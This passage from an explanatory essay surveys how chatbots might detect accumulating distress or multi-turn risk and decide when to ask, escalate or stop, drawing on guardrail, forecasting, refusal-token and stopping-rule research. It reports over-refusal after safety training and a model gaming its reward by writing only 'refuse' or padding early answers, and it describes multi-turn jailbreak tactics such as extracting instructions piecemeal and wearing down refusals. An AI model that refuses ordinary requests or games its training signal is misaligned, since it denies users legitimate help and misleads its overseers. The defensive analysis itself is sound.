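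Under the stopping rule, a flag can justify asking a gentle question even when it doesn't justify closing the chat. With the first section's penalties (19 for a missed stop, 1 for a false one and 10 for abandonment), closing the chat requires a probability of harm above 0.10, and a flag has raised it to only about 0.009. Suppose that an unnecessary question carries a penalty of 0.05, and that asking when the risk is real leaves the same harm of 10 as closing the chat. The threshold for asking is then 0.05/(0.05 + 19 − 10), or about 0.006, which is below the flagged probability.

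Asking the question also gives the chatbot evidence about who is at risk. Suppose 60% of people at risk would say yes when asked about suicidal thoughts, and 1% of the others would. About 8 of the 14 people at risk and 15 of the 1,498 others would then say yes, so roughly one in three people who said yes would be at risk. That justifies a stronger response, such as going through a safety plan or urging the person to call someone now. The other 6 people at risk would say no, so the chatbot shouldn't treat a denial as proof that someone is safe.

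Existing products already adjust their responses to the level of risk to some extent. SonderMind (2026) describes a system that does nothing, shows resources and continues, or, when risk is high, blocks the conversation. Ash shows a crisis banner once its classifier and a second model have confirmed a risk, then monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. The banner doesn't interrupt the conversation, so showing it by mistake does the user little harm.

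Ash also shows why the chatbot itself still has to recognise danger. Among 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 in which the separate classifier had missed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of those. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how imminent it was. When the user later wrote only in that code, the chatbot reacted but the classifier didn't.

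### Warning signs spread over a conversation

A safety layer that acts on flagged messages can miss distress that no single message reveals. Peart and colleagues worked with three mental health support workers to write scenarios of depression, psychosis and domestic abuse around the same 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks. Each scenario contained five cues, none of which was a crisis in itself. The researchers either put all five in one message or spread them through the conversation.

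GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V4 responded as the support workers wanted in 26% to 59% of conversations when the cues appeared together, but in only 3% to 6% when the cues were scattered. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 fell much less, from 68–97% to 59–87%. Both versions contained the same cues, so the models that failed were mostly failing to connect them.

Sword's classifier might do better, since its input includes the earlier turns, but nobody has tested it on these scenarios. It also has to label each new message by whether that message introduces a risk that calls for action, so the woman's bad nights, her tablets and her brother's death could each pass as safe at turns 2, 3 and 4. Farinhas and colleagues recognise that signs too weak to justify action on their own can together indicate a raised risk, but a classifier that labels each turn afresh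 keeps no running total of them.

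## Risk scores that add up over a conversation

Statisticians kept running totals of weak warning signs long before chatbots existed. In *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954), E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge described such a total for factories whose goods might gradually get worse. An inspector who judges each item separately will catch a sudden large fault, but *SPC slides 7*, a set of lecture notes on quality control, points out that this method ignores recent results. Adding up the evidence reveals a small but persistent fault much sooner.

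### The cumulative sum test

To use Page's test on a conversation, a system gives each turn a score x, which is above zero if the turn looks riskier than an ordinary one and below zero if it looks safer. The running total S starts at zero and changes after every turn t:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t)

The system acts when S reaches a threshold h. Here is an invented conversation with h = 2.0:

| Turn | What the user writes | Score | Running total |
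|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He can't see the point of going to work | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | An old friend is coming to dinner on Friday | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | He has stopped opening his post | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | A neighbour is taking his dog | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | He asks how to leave his savings to his sister | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The total reaches the threshold at turn 5. A rule that required a single turn to score 1.0 or more would never have triggered. Lowering that rule's threshold to 0.7 would catch turn 5, but it would also catch everyone else who asks about making a will.

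The formula keeps the total at or above zero, so a long safe conversation can't offset later danger. Without this floor, forty ordinary turns at −0.2 each would bring the total to −8, and the five messages in the table would hardly matter.

The choice of h trades delay against false stops. Page measured both with the average run length, the number of items an inspector can expect to check before acting. It should be long when the goods are fine and short when they aren't. Suppose that every turn scores either 0.5 or −0.5, and that the chance of a 0.5 is 30% in a safe conversation and 80% from the onset turn onwards. Starting from a total of zero, the averages are:

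| h | Turns before a false stop | Turns from onset to action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 115 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 687 | 9.4 |

Each extra point of h adds about three turns of delay and makes false stops six to eight times rarer. This trade-off works very well for a factory making thousands of bolts but less well for a chatbot, because the conversations in Sword Health's test averaged only 14 turns, and a six-turn delay would take up much of a conversation that short.

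*SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting users who gradually talk a model into breaking its rules, calculates each turn's score from its estimated risk, r. It converts r into log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), and subtracts the average log-odds of harmless conversations. If harmless turns typically have a risk of 0.1, a turn with a risk of 0.2 scores 0.81. Three such turns in a row bring the total to 2.43, although each was 80% likely to be harmless.

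A developer should probably subtract somewhat more than the average score of a harmless turn. Subtracting the exact average is a little risky, because harmless turns then score zero on average and chance alone can push the total up. If a harmless turn in the example above were equally likely to score 0.5 or −0.5, the total would take 20 turns on average to reach 2, instead of 115.

*SafeDream* also cites a proof that no other method detects a change sooner at the same rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the designer knows how scores behave before and after the change, and that each turn brings new evidence. Conversations don't satisfy either condition very well. For instance, Sword's classifier reads all the earlier turns before it labels a new one, so adding up its scores could count the woman's remark at turn 7 again at turns 8 and 9.

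### Three signals from the history

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, July 2026) uses the term "conversational risk accumulation" for a conversation that breaks a policy as a whole even though each turn stays below the single-turn threshold. Its framework computes three signals after each turn.

The first signal is topic drift. Software converts the user's opening aim and a summary of the conversation so far into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures the distance between them. The signal is 0 if the meaning hasn't changed and can rise to 2.

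The second is accumulated disclosures. The framework records what the chatbot has revealed about each person, organisation or place, and gives each fact a weight from 0.05 if it is public to 0.35 if it is restricted. It then multiplies the weight disclosed by the square of the share of the profile that is complete, because half a profile is much less than half as revealing as a full one. Three of six equally sensitive facts therefore score 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.125 out of a possible 1.

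The third signal is a falling refusal rate, measured over about six turns. If a chatbot refused in the first three of six turns and answered in the last three, the trend line falls by about 0.26 a turn, which is the value of the signal. The framework uses a crude keyword search to find refusals. When the researchers compared this signal with the labels of Llama Guard 3, an existing model for classifying unsafe content, the two agreed on only 11.5% of 200 samples.

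After converting the first and third signals to a scale from 0 to 1, the framework adds them with default weights:

risk = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosures + 0.20 × fall in refusals

This score adds three signals within a single turn, whereas Page's test adds across turns. Only the disclosure signal accumulates over the conversation. When the risk score crosses a threshold, Mishra and colleagues recommend asking what the user intends, then adding friction such as confirmations, then switching to a more cautious model, and ending the session only if the risk persists.

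### Why the weighted sum did poorly

To test the framework, the researchers generated 1,200 conversations of eight turns. Half were risky. In these, the user gathered forbidden instructions in pieces, wore down the chatbot's refusals, or collected personal details one at a time. Each risky type had harmless counterparts on similar subjects.

They judged detectors mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen risky conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The weighted sum scored 0.598. A threshold set to catch 90% of the risky conversations also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

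The scores behind that average varied widely. The weighted sum scored 0.985 on instructions in pieces and 1.000 on worn-down refusals, but 0.159 on personal details, far worse than guessing. Many of the harmless counterparts were about famous people such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing. The software recognised their names more readily than the invented names in the risky conversations, so it recorded more disclosures in the harmless ones. In a later version with five kinds of risk, the best weights the researchers found put 95% on the refusal trend and scored 0.784.

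Their learned alternative, CRA-Net, is a small neural network that carries information forward from turn to turn. It takes in the three signals and five other numbers, including the length of the reply and the score from an ordinary single-turn filter. Unlike a weighted sum, it can learn that a slight drift matters more when disclosures are also rising.

CRA-Net scored 0.993 on the first set of conversations, partly because it had learned the templates. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini reword the conversations, its score fell to 0.829. They then trained a variant that was penalized if its internal state revealed which kind of risk a conversation contained. This forced it to rely on features that the kinds share. The variant scored 0.919 on both the original and the reworded conversations.

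Neither version dealt well with kinds of risk that were missing from its training. When the researchers trained the basic network on two kinds at a time and tested it on the third, its AUROC was a perfect 1 for worn-down refusals, 0.447 for instructions in pieces, and 0 for personal details. An AUROC of 0 means that the network gave every harmless conversation a higher risk score than every risky one.

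### A dataset that anyone could solve by counting turns

On CoSafe, an older dataset, the weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.9999, but just counting the turns gives a perfect 1.0. In the version that Mishra and colleagues used, all 750 risky conversations have three turns and all 1,050 others have one. The researchers call this a length confound. Length differs along with risk, so a high AUROC doesn't show which one the detector has picked up. Many of the one-turn conversations also contained direct attacks, so that group wasn't harmless.

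A system that ended every chat at turn 2 would make no mistakes on this dataset, but it would cut off the widower from the section on turn limits 38 turns too early. The threshold that suited CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary chats in the researchers' first test. When they compared the risky conversations with ordinary ones that also had three turns, the weighted sum's AUROC dropped to 0.083, because people in the ordinary chats changed the subject more than the attackers did and the drift signal counted that as risk.

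Matching the conversations by subject as well as length removes another shortcut. If every risky conversation mentions poison and no harmless one does, a detector can succeed by spotting the word, and it will then flag a parent who asks about poison because their toddler has swallowed a berry. This matching is hard, as the Marie Curie problem shows. Even deliberately paired conversations differed in how famous their subjects were.

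### Human-written conversations and the choice of threshold

The researchers also tested detectors on three-turn conversations written by people: the 750 from CoSafe and 222 ordinary chats. Qwen3Guard, like Llama Guard 3, is an existing guard model that reads the full text.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.997 |
| CRA-Net, variant | 0.929 |
| CRA-Net | 0.919 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.695 |
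| Weighted sum | 0.063 |

CRA-Net did well for a network trained only on generated conversations, but Qwen3Guard did better without training on any of them. The comparison was probably too easy, since the researchers had removed ordinary chats that contained unsafe key words. But Qwen3Guard also scored 0.992 on the generated conversations with their matched counterparts, so its success doesn't depend entirely on that filter. CRA-Net is useful because it is fast and reports a risk after each turn, along with the signals behind it.

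(Mishra and colleagues also report that Qwen3Guard flagged 100% of the ordinary chats at a threshold meant to catch 90% of the risky ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.997 could flag at most about 3% of them there, so one of the two figures must be wrong or must come from the way they set the threshold.)

Even with a good ranking, the developer still has to choose a threshold. At the threshold the researchers set using generated conversations, CRA-Net caught only 20.7% of the risky human-written conversations and flagged 1.8% of the ordinary ones. A threshold low enough to catch 90% of the risky conversations would have flagged 16.2% of the ordinary ones.

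They recommend instead that the developer first decide what share of ordinary chats the system may flag, then find the threshold that meets that limit and check how many risky conversations it catches. With a limit of 1%, the threshold was 0.492, and the CRA-Net variant caught every risky conversation in the generated test set and flagged none of 1,000 ordinary chats. At 0.476, the threshold their usual method had chosen, the same network flagged all 1,000. Every ordinary chat must therefore have scored between the two thresholds, a range of only 0.016, so a small change in the model or its users could make the system flag nearly all of them.

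### Forecasting a violation

A system that acts when the total is already high may act too late. Recast, also from July 2026, tries to predict the violation before it happens. In *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained it to estimate, after each turn, the probabilities that the first violation will come one turn later, two turns later or three turns later, and the probability that it will come after that or never. The risk score is the sum of the first three probabilities.

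Recast turns each user message and reply into a list of numbers. It compares the latest turn with the recent ones and with a compressed memory of the whole history, and combines the two results into a description of the current risk. It also records how that description has changed since the previous turn. A network then produces the forecast from the full sequence of descriptions and changes up to the current turn.

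One test conversation was about protecting cars from theft. After turn 4, Recast gave a 90% probability that no violation would come within three turns. At turn 5 the user asked about gaps between the protections, and the risk score rose to 0.850, above the warning threshold of 0.5. The chatbot gave detailed help with theft at turn 7. In a matched conversation that stayed on prevention, the score after turn 5 was 0.005. When the researchers deleted turn 3 from the risky conversation, its score at turn 5 fell to 0.004, so the warning depended on the combination of turns.

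Lin and colleagues built such pairs deliberately. Their 10,000 training conversations are half harmful and half harmless, and they made the harmless ones by rewriting harmful ones so that the subject, vocabulary and number of turns stayed much the same. In the main test, Recast gave a warning before the violation in 88.3% of harmful conversations, an average of 2.41 turns ahead among those it caught. It also gave a warning in 12.3% of harmless ones. Other thresholds give a different balance:

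| Warning threshold | Harmful conversations warned in time | Harmless conversations flagged | Average lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91.8% | 18.6% | 3.32 |
| Main result | 88.3% | 12.3% | 2.41 |
| 0.7 | 85.7% | 9.8% | 2.07 |

A warning counts as timely no matter how early it comes. At a threshold of 0.3, warnings come on average more than three turns before the violation. The forecast covers only three turns, so some of those warnings must have predicted a violation earlier than it happened. A premature warning can do harm if the system responds by closing the chat.

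The false-alarm rate rose from 5.3% in conversations of up to three turns to 19.3% in those of eight or more. If every further eight turns carried the same 19.3% risk, about two-thirds of harmless 40-turn conversations would set off an alarm. The harmless conversations were designed to look dangerous, so everyday ones might set off fewer false alarms. But even with a low false-alarm rate per conversation, most warnings in ordinary use would be wrong, for the reason given in the previous section.

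Lin and colleagues also measured how many attacks they could prevent by ending conversations at the first warning. Without any defence, 71.5% of the attacks succeeded, and with Recast 45.9% did. This reduction of about a third is much smaller than the 88.3% might suggest. Attack methods that Recast was not trained on explain some of the shortfall, but even for those it was trained on, the reduction was only 41%. The 88.3% therefore seems a poor guide to how much harm such a system would prevent once attackers are trying to get past it.

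A detector can also do well on finished conversations without being much use for deciding when to stop. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) reports that its detector caught 92.1% of harmful conversations and that 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were harmful. But the detector reads the turns in both directions, so later turns affect how it processes earlier ones. The paper defines an early alarm as the first turn at which the score passes a threshold, but its main results are for whole conversations.

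### From broken rules to distress

All these systems look for violations of a policy, and none of Recast's seven categories is distress. The three signals in Mishra and colleagues' framework would miss most of the sleepless woman's conversation. The disclosure signal measures what the chatbot reveals about people, so it doesn't count what she reveals about herself. Her chatbot refuses nothing before turn 8, so its refusals can't become less frequent before then. Topic drift would rise when she moved from her sleep to her brother, but it would rise just as much for a bereaved person in no danger. CRA-Net has failed on unfamiliar kinds of risk, which is another reason not to expect much from it here without retraining.

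Recast's method should be easier to adapt because it works from the text of each turn. It would need matched conversations, such as two in which bereaved people mention the same tablets and the same bad nights but only one person is in danger. It would also need someone to mark when the danger began, which is harder than with stolen cars, where the first violation is visible in the chatbot's reply. When the psychologists who worked with Areias and colleagues disagreed about distress, they were on average about two turns apart. That is nearly as long as Recast's whole lead, so a forecast could look early by one expert's label and late by another's.

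The scores for single turns are also less reliable for distress. *MHDash* (2026), a test of detectors on mental health dialogues, found that two specially trained classifiers caught 86.8% and 89.5% of cases involving suicidal thoughts but none of those involving a suicide attempt. Adding up scores won't help if the gravest messages score low, so a running total can't replace an alarm for single messages. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two ways of checking mental health chatbots had false crisis alarm rates of 28.4% and 48.1%. That study mainly used single-turn conversations, so the rates aren't comparable with Recast's.

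Such errors matter more in a running total if they are consistent, because random errors tend to cancel out. A detector that scores every mention of death 0.1 too high would raise the widower's total from 0 to 2.0 in twenty turns, even if each of his messages should have scored zero. Page designed his test to detect small, persistent shifts, and this error would produce one because grieving people keep talking about death.

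The total can also fall too quickly. Suppose the woman's remark at turn 7 scores 1.5 and she then switches to recipes, which score −0.3 a turn. By turn 12 the total is back at zero, although nothing she has written suggests that she is safer. Page's test suits a production line, where a run of good bolts is evidence that the machine is working. After a suicidal remark, the developer should keep the total from falling for a while, much as Sword's layer keeps a record that it has escalated.

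A system that monitors distress has an advantage in that it can often ask the user directly. *SafeDream* defines a grey zone just below its alarm level, where it runs a further check before deciding. A chatbot monitoring distress could use such a zone to ask the man at turn 4, when his total was 1.3, how he has been feeling since he gave up the dog. His answer would be better evidence than another turn of guessing, though people sometimes hide suicidal thoughts. The chatbot's reply to his answer also matters. Peart and colleagues cite a study in which models became more likely to acknowledge suicide risk after several disclosures, but 14% of replies still encouraged the user to keep interacting with the chatbot.

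## Training a model to stop at a threshold

A detector that only outputs a score leaves other software to decide what to do with it. A developer could instead train a language model to decide at each turn whether to stop. Researchers have done something close to this for sales calls, and others have tested parts of the method on refusals and on early warnings of depression. A stopping rule for painful conversations would have to combine these parts, which still involves some guesswork.

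### A model that learned to quit sales calls

In *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025) trained a language model to decide when a salesperson should give up on a call. They used 11,627 calls in which a European telecommunications firm offered its mobile customers a new electricity supplier. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale. At 30, 60 and 90 seconds, the model outputs "wait" or "quit" based on the transcript, without speaking in the call.

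Nobody had marked the right moment to quit, so the researchers inferred it from each call's outcome. If a call ended in a sale, the right choice was to wait at every checkpoint. If it failed, the right choice was to quit at the first checkpoint. They also labelled the later checkpoints of failed calls "quit", so that the model would learn to quit even after waiting too long. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce the labels.

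The fine-tuned model gives a probability of quitting, and a threshold turns that into a decision. Manzoor and colleagues set the thresholds in reverse order, starting from the last checkpoint. Once they knew what the model would do at 90 seconds, they could work out the result of waiting at 60 seconds in each call and choose the 60-second threshold with the best average result. Unlike the simple rule in the first section, this procedure takes into account that the system will get another chance to stop.

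On calls held back from training, a version that could quit at 60 or 90 seconds cut total call time by 36% and lost 4 of 132 sales, though the paper's introduction implies a loss of only 2. A version that could also quit at 30 seconds cut the time by 54%. According to the abstract, this version preserved nearly all sales, but the detailed results add up to only 110 sales, a loss of one in six. The firm would still gain, because its salespeople could spend the saved time calling other customers, but a chatbot developer can't make up for abandoning a bereaved user by serving someone else sooner.

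The thresholds also did not carry over fully to a similar campaign the firm ran six months later, with different customers and mostly different salespeople. Without retraining, the faster version kept only 275 of 405 sales, a loss of nearly a third.

Salespeople tended to wait for the words "I'm not interested", which came up in the first minute of only 7.4% of the failed calls. The model responded to subtler signs, such as a conversation stuck on who was calling. A chatbot that waits for an explicit mention of suicide would also miss subtler signs.

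The method works well for sales because the firm knows how each call ended and that an abandoned call earns nothing. A chat log rarely records whether the user was all right afterwards, and it can't show what would have happened if the chatbot had stopped, so human judgements would have to replace the sales figures.

### Learning when to raise an alarm

In the eRisk competition, systems read people's Reddit discussions round by round and try to identify those with depression as early as possible. They cannot withdraw an alarm once they raise it. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, trained a small network to decide when to raise one. Its inputs are the current probability of depression, the change in that probability since the last round, its highest value so far, the round number and the amount of text. The system raises an alarm only after the network's output supports one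 for three rounds in a row.

Learning when to stop barely improved on using a fixed threshold. In the official test of 523 people, the learned version had an error score of 0.07, where lower is better, against 0.08 for a fixed threshold with the same three-round requirement. The fixed threshold was slightly more accurate overall, but the learned version matched it when it also took other people's posts into account. The network was largely learning to copy a fixed threshold, because its training labels mark the first round at which an existing classifier's probability passed 0.5. Chiu, however, presents it as trained to minimise the error score directly.

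That error score would also be a poor fit for a chatbot. It barely penalizes delays of up to about 40 rounds and then rises steeply around round 50, so an alarm at round 7 scores hardly better than one at round 40. But the refusals Jamil and Schmitt tested mostly failed at turn 2.

Chiu's hardest false alarms came from nine people without depression who wrote about it with empathy. Their scores stayed above 0.90 throughout. A chatbot with the same fault would mistake someone asking how to support a depressed friend for the person at risk.

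In *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection*, Thompson, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2025) trained a model to account for delay. They told it how many posts it had read and penalised correct alarms that came after post 30. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, was 0.83 for depression and 0.90 for eating disorders, compared with 0.78 and 0.85 for a similar model without the post count. The time-sensitive error was clearly lower only for eating disorders. The gain may have come mainly from the post count, because the published pseudo-code gives late alarms a fixed loss of 1, which gives training no direction in which to improve the model.

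### A decision before each reply

A chatbot can also decide whether to refuse as part of its own reply. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) began every example reply during fine-tuning with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and the other for ordinary answers. The trained model produces one of these tokens first, and the rest of the reply usually matches it. The model refuses when the probability of the refusal token is above a threshold, which the developer can change without retraining. If the probability is 0.3, the model answers at a threshold of 0.5 and refuses at a threshold of 0.2.

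Jain and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 8B, using Ai2's set of requests that a model should decline. Moving the threshold changed how often the model refused. When they added about 1,000 harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones to training data with about 10,000 refusals, the model caught more of the bad requests for the same number of mistaken refusals. They also gave each of five kinds of refusal its own token, and could mostly adjust one kind without affecting the others. They tested individual requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score stays accurate at turn 30 of a conversation.

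*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to conversations in which a user hides a harmful aim over several turns. Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse. The researchers put the decision at the start because Qi and colleagues found that the opening words of a reply strongly influence the rest. Reinforcement learning rewards the model if, at the last turn, it refuses in a conversation the developer knows is harmful or complies in one the developer knows is harmless.

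| Model | Safe replies to multi-turn attacks | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |

XSTest and XSB are sets of harmless requests that look dangerous. Ma and colleagues describe the drawback as "somewhat higher over-refusal", which understates the problem for a Qwen model that now refuses more than half of the XSB requests.

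Removing the decision line but keeping the assessment reduced safety more than any other change tested. Removing the assessment reduced safety less but made the model refuse more harmless requests. Having the model write both therefore seems worthwhile.

This training doesn't teach a model when to act, because each conversation has a single label and only the last turn earns a reward. Safety fell when Ma and colleagues spread the reward over all the turns, but they were spreading one verdict on the whole conversation rather than judging what the model should have done at each turn. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its safety-trained model tended to refuse at the turn where a conversation shifted towards harm, and gave harmful replies in 15% of multi-turn attacks, compared with 52.5% for the original model.

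### Markers that end the conversation

Research on simulating users bears on whether a model can learn to end a conversation. In *PlatoLM*, Kong, Fan and colleagues (2023) used real conversations with ChatGPT to train a model to ask questions as a person would. They considered adding an end marker to the user's last message but warned that it would make the simulated user leave after one or two rounds, the length of about 44% of the conversations in their data. They also pointed out that people often change the subject, so a pause in the questions doesn't necessarily mean that the conversation is over. They instead cut each conversation off at 2,048 tokens.

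A simulated user that left 44% of conversations within two rounds would have matched the data. But a marker trained this way reflects how often people leave, which could be a poor guide to when a chatbot should stop.

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a simulated user, UserLM-8b, to produce an end marker when it predicts that the conversation is over. They tested it on a separate set of conversations, comparing where it ended them with where people had left.

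| Simulated user | F1 for endings, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| UserLM-8b | 63.5 |
| UserLM-1b | 56.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to play a user | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o, told to play a user | 1.4 |

The F1 score combines the share of a model's endings that were right with the share of real endings it identified. In four-turn conversations, a simulator that tried to leave at every turn would score 40. UserLM-8b scored higher, so it had learned something about timing, but it was still often wrong. GPT-4o almost never left at the right point, although it had instructions for doing so.

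So a model can learn an end marker. But people leave a chat because they have their answer, because dinner is ready, or because a reply upset them, and these departures all look the same in the log. A model trained on them would learn nothing reliable about the turn where the sleepless woman needed a different kind of reply.

### Assembling the parts

A developer could combine these results by having the model write a short assessment and then a decision token before each reply. The developer would train the model to produce the token using turns that clinicians had labelled, then use other conversations to set the threshold.

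| Part of the design | Where researchers have tested it | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decision written before the reply | Hidden harmful aims, by Ma and colleagues | That it works when the user is distressed rather than devious |
| Adjustable threshold on a token | Individual requests, by Jain and colleagues | That the score stays accurate in long conversations |
| Training on "wait" and "quit" labels | Sales calls, by Manzoor and colleagues | That clinicians' labels can replace sales outcomes |
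| Marker for ending a conversation | Simulated users, by Naous and colleagues | That a chatbot can learn when ending is right |

### The training objective

Let h_t be the probability that the model stops at turn t, given that it hasn't stopped already. If a conversation should stop at turn T, the model ought to wait at every turn before T and then stop. The logarithm of the probability that it does so is:

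log(1 − h₁) + log(1 − h₂) + … + log(1 − h_(T−1)) + log h_T

A harmless conversation has no right moment to stop, so it contributes only a log(1 − h_t) term for each turn. Training adjusts the model to maximize the total over all conversations. Statisticians use the same formula to study how long patients survive or machines last. Manzoor and colleagues' training on "wait" and "quit" labels is equivalent, apart from the extra labels they added after T.

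Suppose a conversation should stop at turn 7 and the model gives each of the first six turns a stopping probability of 0.05. If it gives turn 7 a probability of 0.6, the log-likelihood of stopping there is 6 × log 0.95 + log 0.6, or about −0.82. If it gives turn 7 only 0.1, the log-likelihood is about −2.61, and training will raise that probability. For a harmless conversation, training lowers the stopping probability at every turn.

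Stopping turns are rare, so the probabilities will usually be low. Suppose that five out of 100 ten-turn conversations should stop at turn 6. The training data then contain 975 decisions to wait and 5 to stop. A model that couldn't tell the conversations apart would learn a stopping probability of about 0.005 everywhere. A value of 0.1 would be twenty times that and might well justify stopping, but it wouldn't trigger a stop at a threshold of 0.5. The developer should therefore choose the threshold after training instead of assuming that 0.5 is appropriate.

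Clinicians often disagree about T by a turn or two. Instead of forcing them to settle on one turn, the developer can give each possible turn a weight w_k, equal to the share of clinicians who chose it, and average the formula over their choices:

Σ_k w_k × [ log(1 − h₁) + … + log(1 − h_(k−1)) + log h_k ]

The best value of h_t is then w_t divided by the total weight on turn t and all later turns. Suppose ten clinicians read the sleepless woman's conversation, and five would act at turn 7, three at turn 8 and two at turn 9.

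| Turn | Clinicians who chose it | Best h_t under the formula | Best h_t if later turns also count as "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column adds extra labels, as in the sales experiment. A clinician who chose turn 7 would presumably still want the chatbot to act at turn 8 if it had not acted at turn 7, so each clinician's "stop" label applies from the chosen turn onwards. The best h_t is then the share of clinicians who think the chatbot should have acted by turn t.

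This matters most when clinicians disagree widely. If half choose turn 5 and half choose turn 9, the original formula gives a probability of 0.5 at turn 5, zero from turn 6 to turn 8, and 1 at turn 9. A model that did not act at turn 5 would learn to do nothing for the next three turns, which neither group wants. With the extra labels, the probability stays at 0.5 until turn 9. No one has yet tested either version on conversations about distress.

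### Reinforcement learning with simulated users

A model can learn from labels when to act, but not how its action changes the rest of the conversation. The sales model never speaks, so when it waits, the recorded call shows exactly what happens next. But if a chatbot asks the woman whether she is thinking of killing herself, the old log can't show how she would have answered. The developer needs a user who responds, but can't experiment freely on people in danger.

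In reinforcement learning, the chatbot has whole conversations with a simulated user. The danger begins at a turn hidden from the chatbot. At the end of each conversation, the developer adds up the penalties, and the algorithm makes the choices in conversations with lower totals more likely. Unlike the bandit training in the first section, this method can penalise a reply at turn 5 for what it leads to at turn 7.

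Suppose 100 conversations last ten turns each, and 5 of them become risky at turn 6. The penalty is 1 for a false stop and 4 for each turn the model continues from turn 6 onward in a risky conversation.

| Policy | Cost of risky turns | Cost of false stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 25 × 4 = 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Always stop before turn 6 | 0 | 100 × 1 = 100 | 100 |
| Use a detector | 13 × 4 = 52 | 8 × 1 = 8 | 60 |

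The detector stops four of the five risky conversations after two bad turns each and misses the fifth, which runs for five bad turns. It also wrongly stops eight conversations. If it caught those four one turn sooner, the developer should accept up to 16 more false stops in exchange.

With these penalties, using a detector is better than never stopping only if risky conversations are fairly common. In 100,000 conversations with 150 risky ones, the 0.15% used earlier, never stopping gives a total penalty of 3,000. The detector, with the same error rates as before, gives nearly 10,000, almost all of it from false stops. It would have to stop fewer than about 1.4% of safe conversations to do better than never stopping. It is sensible to train on a mixture with many risky conversations so that the model learns to recognise them, but the developer then has to reset the threshold for ordinary use.

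The example also leaves out the harm of abandoning the user. If closing the chat on a person in danger adds 10 to the total, the detector's four correct stops add 40 and bring its total to 100, which is no better than never stopping. If the chatbot asks a kind question in those four cases instead, and each question adds 2, the total is 68.

Researchers have built several of the necessary pieces. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) trains a simulated counsellor to choose among cognitive behavioural therapy techniques. A second model plays the person seeking help, and a third, calibrated on 432 human-annotated cases, scores the exchange. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) proposes using a harm classifier as the reward.

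It isn't clear that reinforcement learning would beat training on labels. In the sales experiment, it raised expected sales by at most 4%, compared with 37% for the model trained on labels, and many runs failed. But Manzoor and colleagues used reinforcement learning on networks much smaller than GPT-4.1, so that result may not apply to a large model. Chiu lists reinforcement learning among the methods that didn't help.

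### Stopping too readily

Within a risky conversation, the training algorithm rewards stopping too early almost as much as stopping on time. Suppose it compares four attempts with the same simulated user in the example above. One stops at the onset and gets a penalty of 0, one stops too early, at turn 3, and gets 1, one stops after two bad turns and gets 8, and one never stops and gets 20. The average penalty is 7.25, and the first two attempts are well below it, so the algorithm strongly encourages both. The model can learn that stopping at turn 3 is usually a mistake only from harmless conversations, and it learns this best if they resemble the risky ones.

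The developer therefore has to choose how many harmless conversations to include. Ma and colleagues used equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations. Adding more harmful ones made the model better at resisting human attackers but greatly increased unnecessary refusals. Adding more harmless ones reduced those refusals only slightly. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), which trains models to abstain from questions with missing information, lets the developer explicitly set the share of unanswerable conversations.

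A model can also score well without doing the job. Ma and colleagues noticed that a model could get the highest reward for the right decision label by writing "refuse" and nothing else, so they required a reply. When they limited only the total length of a conversation, the model wrote long answers to the easy early turns and reached the limit before the hard ones. A model penalized for every risky turn might similarly learn to shorten conversations, for instance by answering coldly until the user left. The developer would have to count such departures as stops.

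### Rewards for engagement

Companies have a commercial reason to reward long conversations. If the developer in the example also gave the model 4 points for every turn the user stayed, those points would cancel the penalty for every risky turn. The model would gain nothing by stopping at the onset and would lose more points than before for each false stop, so never stopping would score at least as well as any other policy. A smaller bonus would still delay the stop in uncertain cases.

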